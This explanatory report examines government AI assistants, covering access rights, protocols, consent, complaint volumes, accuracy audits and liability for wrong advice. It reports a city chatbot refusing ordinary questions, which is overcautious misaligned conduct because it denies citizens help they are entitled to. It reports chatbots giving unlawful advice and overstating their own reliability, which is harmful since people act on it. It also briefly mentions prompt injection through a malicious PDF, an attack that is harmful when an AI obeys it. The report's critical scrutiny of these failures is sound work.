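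Legislation passed in Brussels in early 2024 lets public bodies go digital if they still serve people at a counter, by phone and by post. Associations and two trade unions sued because the legislation allowed exceptions. *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise* (2025), from Belgium's Cour constitutionnelle, reports that the court dismissed the case but gave them much of what they wanted. Under the ruling, any substitute for the three routes must also be non-digital, such as travelling visits, and must offer at least equivalent service. An authority can't drop this guarantee on the grounds of disproportionate cost.

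The federal government first proposed a weaker guarantee. Its minister for modernisation, Vanessa Matz, wants every federal procedure online by 2030, with at least one free non-digital alternative, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*. The literacy association Lire et Ecrire and its allies wanted counter, phone and post, and 429 organisations signed an open letter asking for all three in January 2026. Lire et Ecrire's *PV Atelier Loi Matz*, the minutes of a campaign workshop, records that Matz's office agreed in March to defend this, although her coalition partners still had to accept it. In mid-July the lower house passed a government bill on the accessibility of public websites and apps by 134 votes to none, together with a member's proposal to require a non-digital alternative, according to La Chambre's *Votes propositions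 et projets de loi* (2026).

Austria amended its E-Government Act in 2024 so that people can still deal with authorities and courts on paper. Gerald Loacker of the liberal NEOS party mocked the amendment as an anti-e-government law (Austrian Parliament, 2024). Members were still disputing how much it guarantees in July 2026, when the Green MP Süleyman Zorba said that a non-digital option must remain wherever possible and a heckler replied that this wasn't so at the tax office (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

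Germany's federal government applies "digital only" to certain services for businesses and "digital first" to services for citizens. Under "digital first", people who don't want to use the online service can get support at a local office, according to a reply to the Bundestag. That could mean a clerk handles a paper form or helps them fill in the online one.

People often have a clearer right to speak to a human at a company than at a public body. Spain's law of December 2025 lets customers of large firms ask for a person, but Prajapati points out that it doesn't bind public bodies. Offaly Independent's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) reports that Irish shoppers got a similar right in July 2026. From January 2027, Californians will be able to demand a human customer service agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day, according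 to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

### What happens to the counter

Governments that introduce assistants usually promise that nothing will close. Singapore says its new chatbot doesn't replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). But human channels can still come under pressure. In summer 2023, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, closed its self-assessment phone line for three months and pointed callers to its online services, including a digital assistant. In March 2024 it announced that the line would close for half of every year, then dropped the plan a day later after an outcry. In the United States, the Social Security Administration announced large staff cuts in early 2025 and put an AI agent on its main phone line later that year. Both bodies were short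 of money or staff anyway, so neither case shows that a chatbot caused a closure, but having an assistant makes such cuts easier to defend.

Running two channels costs more than running one, and the cost per visit to a counter rises as people move online. Suppose a counter costs €200,000 a year, mostly in rent and wages. Each visit costs €10 if there are 20,000 a year, and €50 if there are 4,000. The financial case for closing the counter is therefore strongest when the only people still using it are those who can't use anything else.

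A NEOS speaker in the Austrian Parliament proposed a compromise in which everyone keeps offline access through one central contact point, and agencies don't have to maintain every parallel paper route. Service centres in Shanghai and Ukraine work similarly. Sharing a counter spreads the rent over many agencies and helps people who can't go online. It protects much less against errors or unlawful orders if the clerk just types the visitor's question into the state assistant and reads out the reply. To protect against those, the clerk needs access to the rules and records, and the authority to overrule the assistant.

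## The case for several competing assistants on common standards

In India a customer can pay a street vendor by phone even if one uses Google Pay and the other uses PhonePe or a bank's own app, because all these apps send payments over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared system with published rules. Supporters of competing assistants want dealings with the state to work in much the same way. Governments would publish their rules and let assistants connect to their services in a standard way, and each person would choose which assistant to use.

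In *Cutting Through the Noise*, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes this as a choice between a platform and a protocol. A platform is an interface, managed by one body, that gives citizens direct access to services. A protocol is a set of open standards that lets independent systems work together, so nobody controls what every user sees. The Center's example of the protocol approach is India Stack, a set of shared components for identity, payments and data-sharing that includes UPI. Any bank, company or agency can build its own one-stop shop on these components. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also lists "protocols, not platforms" among its principles for digital public infrastructure.

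The Center's platform example is Estonia's Bürokratt, an awkward choice because that network of chatbots is centralized only in the sense that the state runs it.

The Center sees advantages in both platforms and protocols. A platform grows only as fast as citizens adopt its single interface, while a protocol lets many firms reach different groups. But a government that runs a platform can enforce one standard of service and change everything at once. Under a protocol, it has to govern through technical standards and regulation, which is slower. Assistants would also compete only at the top layer of the system, so they would all still depend on the same identity service.

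### One errand from start to finish

A woman who receives a carer's benefit and has started working longer hours might ask the assistant she has chosen to check whether she still qualifies and to report the change. Most of the parts needed for this already exist, but not yet in one system.

The assistant first has to prove whom it acts for, and it should do so without access to the citizen's password. It sends her to the state's own sign-in page, where she logs in. The identity service then issues the assistant a token, a small signed file that identifies her and lists the assistant's registration number and permissions. Linking a bank account to a budgeting app works in much the same way.

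Before the service issues the token, the page shows her that it will let the assistant read her current award and recorded earnings, and submit one change of earnings, until Friday. India's account aggregators, licensed intermediaries that carry financial records from banks to lenders, already store consent as a standard file listing the purpose, the data and the period. The agency's software enforces the limit, so a PDF containing malicious instructions can't make the assistant fetch her medical records.

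The assistant then sends the benefits office a request with fixed fields, and the office replies with the result, the regulation it applied, the records it used and the deadline for an appeal. If the office sent just a refusal, the assistant could only pass it on. With these details, it might notice that the office had ignored her pension contributions, half of which don't count as earnings under Britain's Carer's Allowance.

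She now sees the corrected form exactly as the office will receive it. When she approves it, her phone produces a signature

s = Sign(k, H(m))

where *m* is the text of the form, *H* is a hash function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and *k* is a key that never leaves her phone. If the assistant changes one digit after she approves, the fingerprint changes too, the signature no longer fits and the office's software rejects the form.

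The government office sends the citizen a signed, time-stamped receipt, which she keeps. A welfare adviser or a tribunal can read it later. A competing assistant can read it too, so she can change supplier without losing her history.

### Whose side the assistant is on

Suppose a woman who receives a benefit has earned slightly more than its limit allows. A state assistant can correctly tell her the limit and remind her to report the extra pay. An adviser who works for her would also tell her to report it, since loyalty to her doesn't mean helping her lie. But the adviser would then ask about her pension and what she pays for care while she is at work, and would tell her whether an appeal was worth the trouble. A ministry could program its assistant to ask the same questions, but it is also responsible for the benefits bill, and few people outside would notice if it removed those questions.

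For centuries, the law of agency has governed people who act on behalf of someone else, known as the principal. An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, stay within the authority the principal gave, disclose conflicts of interest and not profit at the principal's expense. In return, whatever the agent does within that authority binds the principal. Software can't owe these duties, so they would have to fall on the company that supplies it.

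Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended the idea to data. In a 2016 article he argued that some digital companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, share a lot of information with them and can't check how they use it. He called these companies information fiduciaries and said they owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of a company funded by advertising already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with the users'. That objection is weaker for an assistant funded by its users' fees, but people who can't pay those fees get a worse assistant.

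India has written part of Balkin's idea into law. Under its data protection rules of November 2025, people can give and withdraw permission to use their data through a registered company called a "consent manager". The company must act in a fiduciary capacity towards them and avoid conflicts of interest with the firms that want the data.

Choosing a commercial assistant over the state's doesn't guarantee that it will be loyal to the user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. They expect the big technology companies to produce "platform agents", go-betweens that serve the company and know their users "like a close friend". They want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which would answer only to the user and could run on her own device or in an encrypted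 private cloud. In their terms, a state assistant is also a go-between, and it decides which requests are possible.

Human advocates already work on these terms. An American tax preparer who knowingly uses a client's return for another purpose without consent commits a crime. British welfare-rights advisers at charities and councils help people fill in disability claims and represent them at tribunals for free. For Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an adviser normally needs the claimant's explicit consent on a specific matter, and that consent lapses when the matter is settled or soon afterwards. The token in the example applies the same rule in software.

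The tax software business also shows how an advocate's interests can diverge from those of the people it helps. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, paid $141 million in 2022 to settle claims by all 50 American states that it had advertised free filing that most people couldn't get. It had also lobbied for years against a free government filing tool. The Internal Revenue Service launched one, Direct File, in 2024, and the Trump administration dropped it before the 2026 filing season. A company that makes money because forms are difficult has a reason to oppose simplifying them, and an AI company selling help with benefits would have the same reason.

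### What governments have opened so far

Governments have mostly given outside assistants access to information. The main tool is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside data and software. An agency runs an MCP server, which describes the searches it can perform, and any compatible assistant can request them.

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which keeps the official record of federal documents, opened such a server in January 2026, as Price (2026) noted in *US Government Publishing (GPO) Office Begins Public Preview*. GPO explains in *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* that this lets models reach up-to-date official information without anyone training a special model. According to beSpacific's *How Congress Is Wiring Its Data for the AI Era*, GPO's Mark Caudill said the office also wanted to avoid having to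 choose the "best" AI agent, a reason close to the argument for protocols.

Outside companies can also make an agency's content available to AI assistants. GOV.UK publishes its pages through a free interface for programmers, which a private company, MCPBundles, has used to build a connector that works with Claude and ChatGPT. MCPBundles' *Connect GOV.UK Content to any MCP client in minutes* includes a notice that the company is not affiliated with GOV.UK.

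Accuracy is the strongest practical argument for an official assistant, and connections like these may weaken it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that Chat's accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent, and that it beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. Some of that lead may come from better access to the pages rather than a better assistant. Paubox's *Feds adopt open-source protocol to connect AI chatbots with public data* describes a pilot by Mendoza, Aronson and other technology fellows in the US government, in which the accuracy of ChatGPT and Gemini on two federal datasets went from near 0 to 95 per cent once MCP connected them to the data. But the fellows were asking for things like exact county figures, which a model can hardly guess but can copy once it has the table. The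 gain would probably be much smaller for a question like whether a carer still qualifies, because the assistant would have to apply several rules to facts about her.

Official adoption is still limited. FedScoop found only the Census Bureau on the General Services Administration's public list of such servers. Boost's *The future of government in an agent-driven world* (2026) reports that an OECD review of 200 government uses of AI included no fully deployed assistants that take actions in dealings between citizens and the state. Diia.AI's income certificate service is an exception, but the state owns that assistant.

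A few sectors have allowed outside software to handle transactions for longer. Since 2019 British businesses above the VAT threshold have had to file through commercial programs that connect to the tax authority, HMRC, and since April 2026 the same has applied to income tax reports from sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 a year from that work. HMRC publishes a list of programs it recognises. The taxpayer authorises one on HMRC's own sign-in page, and the permission expires after 18 months. HMRC offers no software of its own, so most of these taxpayers have to use an intermediary. When a government opens its systems to outside software but withdraws its own service, people can choose a provider but still have to use one.

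In the United States, HealthCare.gov lets approved private websites enrol people in health insurance. Officials wrote the rules for such services with accounting packages and insurance brokers in mind. A general-purpose assistant that could deal with any office on any subject would need rules on who may register, what it may ask for and who can remove it from the register.

### Money, gatekeepers and fraud

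Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that anyone can get a model to write text for free, but the most capable agents cost money. Wealthy people already have accountants and lawyers, so even a middling free assistant may narrow the gap between them and everyone else. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the service. If a benefit goes to everyone who meets the conditions, one person's better assistant takes nothing from anyone else. If there is a queue or a fixed budget, as with social housing or grants, a better-written application wins a place or money that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

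Kapoor and colleagues want governments to give the public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. A simpler remedy would be for the state to keep its own free assistant as one competitor among several, using the same connections as the others. This assistant would also serve people who don't want to choose one.

Payments in India are the best test of whether open standards prevent concentration, and the result is discouraging. PhonePe and Google Pay together handle more than four-fifths of payments on UPI, the country's shared payment system. In 2020 the body that runs UPI announced that no app should carry more than 30 per cent, but it has kept postponing the deadline, and in late 2024 moved it to the end of 2026. Enforcing the cap would mean turning hundreds of millions of people away from apps they like. Still, an Indian who dislikes PhonePe can switch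 in minutes and pay the same people as before, which a user of a single state app can't do.

Assistants would be harder to leave than payment apps. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people stay with an assistant that has learned about them for years because it serves them much better than a new one could. Receipts in a common format would let them take their official history to a new assistant, but not everything the old one had picked up from conversation. Assistants from different companies may also run on the same model and share its mistakes. The companies help shape the standards too. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel at the India AI Impact Summit where US officials discussed protocols for agents with four American AI companies, including Anthropic.

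HealthCare.gov shows what happens when a government gives outsiders access to its systems with weak checks on consent. In the first eight months of 2024, the agency that runs it received about 275,000 complaints that brokers had enrolled people or switched their plans without permission. Brokers earn commission on each enrolment, and they had needed little more than a name, a date of birth and a state to reach someone's record. The agency suspended hundreds of brokers and began requiring customers to join a three-way call with the marketplace before a new broker could change their plan.

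The broker would have failed in the carer's transaction, because she has to log in herself and sign the exact form. These steps don't stop fraud by the claimant. Schmitz and colleagues list a Brazilian disability benefit for which people submitted AI-generated medical certificates. Getting the record directly from the clinic through the exchange layer would prevent that.

Liability is less settled. If an assistant reports the wrong income, the office will ask the claimant to repay any overpayment, since under agency law the assistant's act counts as hers. The same rule applies to American taxpayers when a preparer makes a mistake. The signed form and the receipt would at least show whether she gave the wrong figure, the assistant misread it or the office misapplied the rules. A government could also make insurance a condition of registration, just as English solicitors must be insured.

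### Complaints by machine

Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service in England, has had to deal with citizens' AI assistants earlier than most offices. In a December 2025 briefing, *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, it stated that AI-written submissions can "increase volume, raise expectations of rapid resolution, and contribute to complexity" if they are less tailored or contain inaccuracies. It listed AI third among the causes of rising demand, after pressure on public services and greater public awareness of ombudsmen.

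Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), called AI "a bit of a double-edged sword" in March 2026, according to the transcript of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026). She welcomed the better access it gives people to complaints and to justice generally. But she said that when a caseworker turns down a complaint, a 20-page challenge may arrive half an hour later, often citing irrelevant legislation. She expected the number of complaints leading to an investigation to rise by more than 25 per cent that year, and the queue of unallocated cases to grow from about 3,400 to about 5,500 a year later.

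The office, which took the name Public Service Ombudsman in October 2026 (*Same purpose, new name*), copes with demand by scoring each case out of ten and investigating only those above a threshold. In November 2025 it raised the threshold from two to three. Hilsenrath gave the example of someone in moderate pain because of delayed surgery as a case scoring three. So the extra demand, whatever its source, meant that some people did not get an investigation they would otherwise have had, including people who had written their complaints by hand.

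Other offices report the same trend:

| Body | Reported change |
|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | complaints up 54% in 2025, inquiries up 19% |
| Local government ombudsman, England | complaints up 33% in the latest year |
| German social courts | caseload up 55% in 2025 in some courts |

The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that chatbots are directing more people to the European Ombudsman. Its figures imply that inquiries fell from about 18 to about 14 per hundred complaints. Either more of the new complaints were weak or outside the Ombudsman's remit, or the office ran short of staff. The English figure, from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2026), covers every type of council service, which is consistent with a general cause such as AI but also with general discontent.

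The German figure comes from Schmitz and colleagues, who collected 84 such surges in 11 jurisdictions. They included a surge only if an official or another credible source blamed AI for it, so their data can't show how much AI contributed. Some of the surges also began before ChatGPT existed. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026), the legal scholars Guy and Tomlinson treat AI's role in the British caseload as an open question too.

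Many of the complaints are justified. The ombudsman upheld, wholly or partly, 75 per cent of the cases it investigated in 2024–25, and its Scottish counterpart upheld 86 per cent. In March 2026 the ombudsman, Paula Sussex, gave MPs a figure of around 60 per cent. The drop might be a first sign of weaker cases, although the 75 and 60 per cent figures may not measure the same thing. In her *Annual report 2025 to 2026* she wrote that complaints "are not a problem to be managed" and called them a source of intelligence about failing services.

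Some people who send machine-written requests blame the offices. Peter Beckett, who runs a website on EU nicotine policy, wrote in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (2026) that the European Commission often ignores requests for documents for months and finds excuses to withhold the interesting ones. He is building an agent to file requests and appeals by email. Offices that counted on people giving up will no longer be able to, because the software can keep filing.

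Governments can respond quickly with fees, limits on submissions or compulsory appointments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work but warn that fees and in-person requirements fall hardest on poorer and more vulnerable people, whom assistants were meant to help. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions plans its spending on the assumption that many people won't claim benefits they are entitled to, so assistants that raise take-up could push a government to cut those benefits. A good state assistant would have the same effect, but a ministry can slow down only its own assistant.

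Common standards would partly reduce the burden of long and frequent requests on government offices. In 90 per cent of the 84 cases, requests had become longer or more complex, and most of the services accepted free text. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. An assistant that has to send fixed fields can't submit requests of that length, and an office that knows who each request comes from can limit the number per person. Complaints and appeals are harder to fit into fields because people need to explain what happened to them in their own words.

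The ombudsman at first withheld details of its scoring, partly because it knew complainants were using AI and wanted a fair result. Anyone with a good assistant could have written a complaint to fit the criteria. In March 2026 Hilsenrath told MPs that the ombudsman would publish a clearer explanation in April, along with suggested questions for people to ask whatever AI they use.

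## Wrong answers and who pays for them

People commonly lose money and time by acting on wrong official advice, and those who complain to an ombudsman have usually lost one or the other already. Clerks also give wrong advice, so it matters whether a state AI assistant makes more mistakes than the staff it replaces, and whether anyone compensates the people affected.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

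In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, a website that the mayor called a "one-stop shop" for city services. The chatbot drew on more than 2,000 official web pages through Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, asked it questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might have. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, it answered that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The law forbids all of this, with rare exceptions for landlords. Quartz noted that the voucher rule has applied since 2008, so a recent change in the law doesn't explain that wrong answer.

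These answers would mostly have harmed people other than those who asked. A restaurant owner who believed the chatbot would have kept money belonging to the waiters, and the waiters would not have known that a city website had led to it.

Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online and promised to fix it (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The city put a stronger warning on the page to double-check everything and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

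Later the city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. By 2025 it often refused questions it should have answered, according to the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor. In one of the city's own reports, the chatbot had left 23 of 48 such questions unanswered, including who the mayor was. It refused the auditors' question about business rubbish collection, then gave a detailed reply when they asked the identical question again. It gave nothing useful on summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but plenty for a "5 year old kid", so people still learning English may get worse answers.

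The city claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy. The auditors found that it had calculated this using a total smaller than the number of questions people had asked. Using the full number gave between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. User ratings don't show the error rate. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors counted that as 71 per cent dissatisfied. The city counted it as about 2 per cent, which would be right only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied.

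Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put it on a list of possible savings. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), he said it cost around half a million dollars, against a budget gap of $12 billion. By 4 February the city had taken it down. Neither the reporters nor the auditors counted the people who had acted on a wrong answer, and it's hard to see how they could have.

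Checking answers one at a time would miss some bad advice. In January 2024 Austria's public employment service launched Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Users soon noticed that it suggested IT to men and gender studies or catering to women with the same qualifications. No single answer was false, since a woman can go into catering. The bias shows up only when someone compares the answers to two questions that differ only in the sex of the person asking.

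### What "90 per cent accurate" covers

Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat for longer than New York tested its chatbot, and published more. In a web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a later four-week pilot inside a test version of the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions. The 90 per cent accuracy score mentioned earlier came from this testing.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team checked the chatbot's answers. Developers ran each new version against stored questions with known good answers, and a language model scored the results. Specialists from the Service and other departments read samples of conversations. Software also monitors live use and flags doubtful answers for staff. The team assessed whether answers kept to the retrieved pages, addressed the question, and were accurate, complete and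 consistent. It also considered whether they might embarrass the government.

Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK applies to its own pages, and Government Digital Service reports that the failures often answered only part of the question. Staff reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If the 90 per cent accuracy score comes from those, the sampling error is only about 1.6 points either way. The assistant answered just 88 per cent of in-scope questions, which matters more than the sampling error. If the accuracy score covers only the answers it gave, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer.

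In the web pilot, people who worded a question ambiguously sometimes got no answer, so the developers let the assistant ask a clarifying question. They also changed the search to favour current guidance, added a step that separates greetings and requests for personal advice from questions GOV.UK pages can answer, and had the assistant give a partial answer where the site covers only part of the subject. Newer models from Anthropic also helped.

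The assistant's developers don't patch individual answers, because it has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages and each improvement has to work across all of them. This weakens the argument that a single assistant lets the government correct a mistake once for everybody. Staff can correct a page that is wrong, but if the model gives a wrong answer from a correct page, the mistake may come back when the next person words the question differently.

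The government released the assistant quietly in March 2026 and officially launched it in May. By then the app had 563,000 registered users, and using the assistant was optional, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. That month the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, asked it some common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest doesn't by itself require a tax return, but told the testers that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the bill could be large.

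When the testers asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back the winter fuel payment, the assistant began its answer with a confident no. But the threshold is £35,000 of total taxable income, so £3,000 of other taxable income would change the answer to yes. The Times found a similar problem with childcare, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. A parent earning £99,000 asked about a £1,000 rise and was told that no upper limit affected people at that level. Tax-free childcare ends above £100,000, so after the rise, a single pound of savings interest would end the entitlement.

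The pension and childcare answers were arguably right on the facts as typed. They were unsafe because the person hadn't mentioned the deciding fact and didn't know she should. The developers had added clarifying questions before the launch, but the assistant asks them when the wording is ambiguous, and "my pension is £33,000" doesn't sound ambiguous.

Ukraine has published much less about Diia.AI, although the assistant acts for people as well as informing them. By May 2026 users could pay traffic fines and order residence certificates in the chat. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reported that the ministry gave figures for reach and speed but none for errors, and had described no way to appeal against what the assistant does. The ministry did report that a separate AI in Diia's support service closes more than 90 per cent of enquiries, though an enquiry also closes when the person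 gives up.

### Eleven models working from memory

People without a state assistant can ask an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison should include the chatbot's mistakes. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The questions imitate the style of online forum posts, and the imagined askers vary in age, income and education. Eleven models then answered some of the questions without web access.

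Another model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the expected answer. If an answer makes *n* claims, of which *s* have support, and the expected answer contains *k* facts, then

precision = s / n, recall = min(s / k, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average scores ran from about 0.75 to 0.87. The median was higher than the average for every model because a minority of very bad answers lowered the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, so the lower-scoring half of its answers must have averaged between 0.62 and 0.66. The models declined to answer less than 2 per cent of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves 12 per cent of in-scope questions unanswered.

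The Open Data Institute, where several members of the team work, gives examples of the errors a low score can reflect. One model incorrectly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Another told a pregnant woman she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where that grant doesn't exist.

Even these scores may be too high. The judge was a small model, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest even though it made on average about 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. To give it 0.87, the judge had to find support for more than three-quarters of Haiku's claims in a reference text of perhaps 80 words. A strict judge would probably have found support for fewer. But most people's chatbots can now search the web, and stronger models have come out since, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how a good assistant performs in late 2026.

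### How well people do it

Ian Murray, then Britain's digital minister, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". The few audits of human helplines make this plausible for general questions.

In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, made 420 calls to the Medicare helpline, asking each of six questions 70 times. Staff answered 61 per cent correctly and 29 per cent wrongly, and the rest got no answer. In another test that year, of the lines doctors' offices called about billing rules, only 4 per cent of 300 calls produced a correct and complete answer.

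Between February and May 2025, auditors in Canada made 167 calls to the tax agency's helplines with general questions. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), agents gave accurate answers to 17 per cent of the questions on individual tax, 56 per cent on benefits and 54 per cent on business tax. Agents did far better when they could open the caller's file. In a sample of recorded calls about individual tax, 93 per cent of answers about the caller's own account were accurate, compared with 50 per cent of answers to general questions.

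In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency objected that the 17 per cent came from only 50 calls. It monitors more than 100,000 recordings a year and puts its own accuracy at 92 per cent. The auditors had checked that monitoring too. The agency's reviewers had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found half of them incomplete. In one case, a reviewer had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

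The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five of the six. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told reporters that Charlie was a little more accurate than an agent, according to a Canadian Press story that CJME republished. Six questions are too few to support that comparison, since two correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. Charlie cost C$18 million and had answered more than 18 million questions in nearly six years, or about a dollar per question, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie's scripted replies with a generative version that scored about 90 per cent in tests before release.

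| Service | Operator's own figure | Outside testers' result |
|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot, 2025 | over 95% | 84.8–92.7%, recalculated from the city's data |
| Canadian tax helpline, 2025 | 92% | 17% (individual tax), 54% (business tax), 56% (benefits), general questions only |
| Charlie, before its upgrade | 70% in one period | 2 of 6 |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2026 | 90% | lower on tax, according to LITRG, from a small sample |

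Operators always report higher accuracy than outside testers do. Part of the gap is fair, because outsiders pick awkward questions while an operator's sample includes all the easy ones. But the Canadian and New York auditors also found operators marking their own systems' answers generously, so any government's claim of 90 per cent accuracy needs an outside check on the same kind of questions.

### Twenty thousand wrong answers a month

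If an assistant answers a million questions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, it gives 20,000 wrong answers a month. That error rate would be far lower than any in the table, but the errors would still affect some people more than others.

Suppose nine questions in ten are simple, such as how to renew a passport, and the assistant gets only 0.5 per cent of them wrong. The error rate *x* on the complicated tenth then has to satisfy

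0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × x = 0.02

which gives *x* = 0.155. Simple questions account for 4,500 of the wrong answers and complicated ones for 15,500. Someone whose questions are all complicated, because she is separated, works irregular hours and looks after a disabled child, has an 81 per cent chance of at least one wrong answer in ten. Someone with ten simple questions has a 5 per cent chance.

The proportions are invented, but the evidence suggests the same pattern. The Canadian agency said it did poorly on general questions because the answers depend on individual circumstances and changing rules. The British testers got wrong answers from GOV.UK Chat on this kind of question. Human helplines have the same weakness, so people with complicated lives get worse service from either, though a human agent can at least hear hesitation and ask another question. An assistant could check many of the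 missing facts itself if the state let it read the person's records, and being able to check them may be why human agents did so well with the file open.

Some errors also stay hidden. If the assistant wrongly tells people that they qualify for a benefit, an official eventually refuses the claim or demands the money back, and they may complain. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people, but it sent them letters they could take to a lawyer. People who are wrongly told that they don't qualify never apply, so they have no such letter. Complaints and user ratings will therefore undercount the answers that cost people most.

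### What the law does with the loss

At a panel in March 2024, shortly before the reporters published their tests, New York's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that a city couldn't risk losing people's trust. It is also nearly true that such a lawsuit can't happen to a government.

Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death in 2022. Air Canada's chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement,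 carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

A Canadian misled by the tax agency is worse off than one misled by an airline. David Rotfleisch, a tax lawyer, told The Canadian Press that such taxpayers "have no recourse" for the tax itself, although they can ask for relief from interest and fees. Judges decide what the tax act means, whatever an official told the taxpayer. One judge, quoted in Mondaq's *Rely on the CRA at your own peril*, admitted that the result may seem "a little shocking" to people who asked for guidance. The government's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete and accurate information, but judges ruled in 2024 that it has no legal force. When an MP asked the agency's head in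 2025 who pays for its mistakes, the taxpayer or the agency, he replied "It is a problem", according to the Western Standard.

The American rule is older and stricter. Charles Richmond, a retired welder for the US Navy, had a disability pension that stopped if he earned too much. He asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn, and they told him a rule that Congress had already changed. He took extra work driving a school bus and lost $3,993 in pension. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled against him, because the constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorised them. Otherwise an official could spend public money by giving wrong advice. The court also feared that agencies liable for every mistake would give the public less information. Suing for negligence rarely works either, because the law that allows such suits against the federal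 government excludes claims of misrepresentation.

Congress has made exceptions. For example, someone who didn't apply for a Social Security benefit because an agency employee misinformed her can have her claim backdated. But Congress wrote that rule with human staff in mind, and the agency now has an AI agent on its main phone line. A caller the AI misinforms may have to argue that software counts as an employee.

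English courts can hold a public body to its assurances under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing the home of Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, because the authority had promised she could live there for as long as she chose. In 2023 the High Court used the doctrine against the Department for Work and Pensions, which was trying to recover more than £8,000 of Universal Credit it had overpaid a claimant after assuring her that she was entitled to it.

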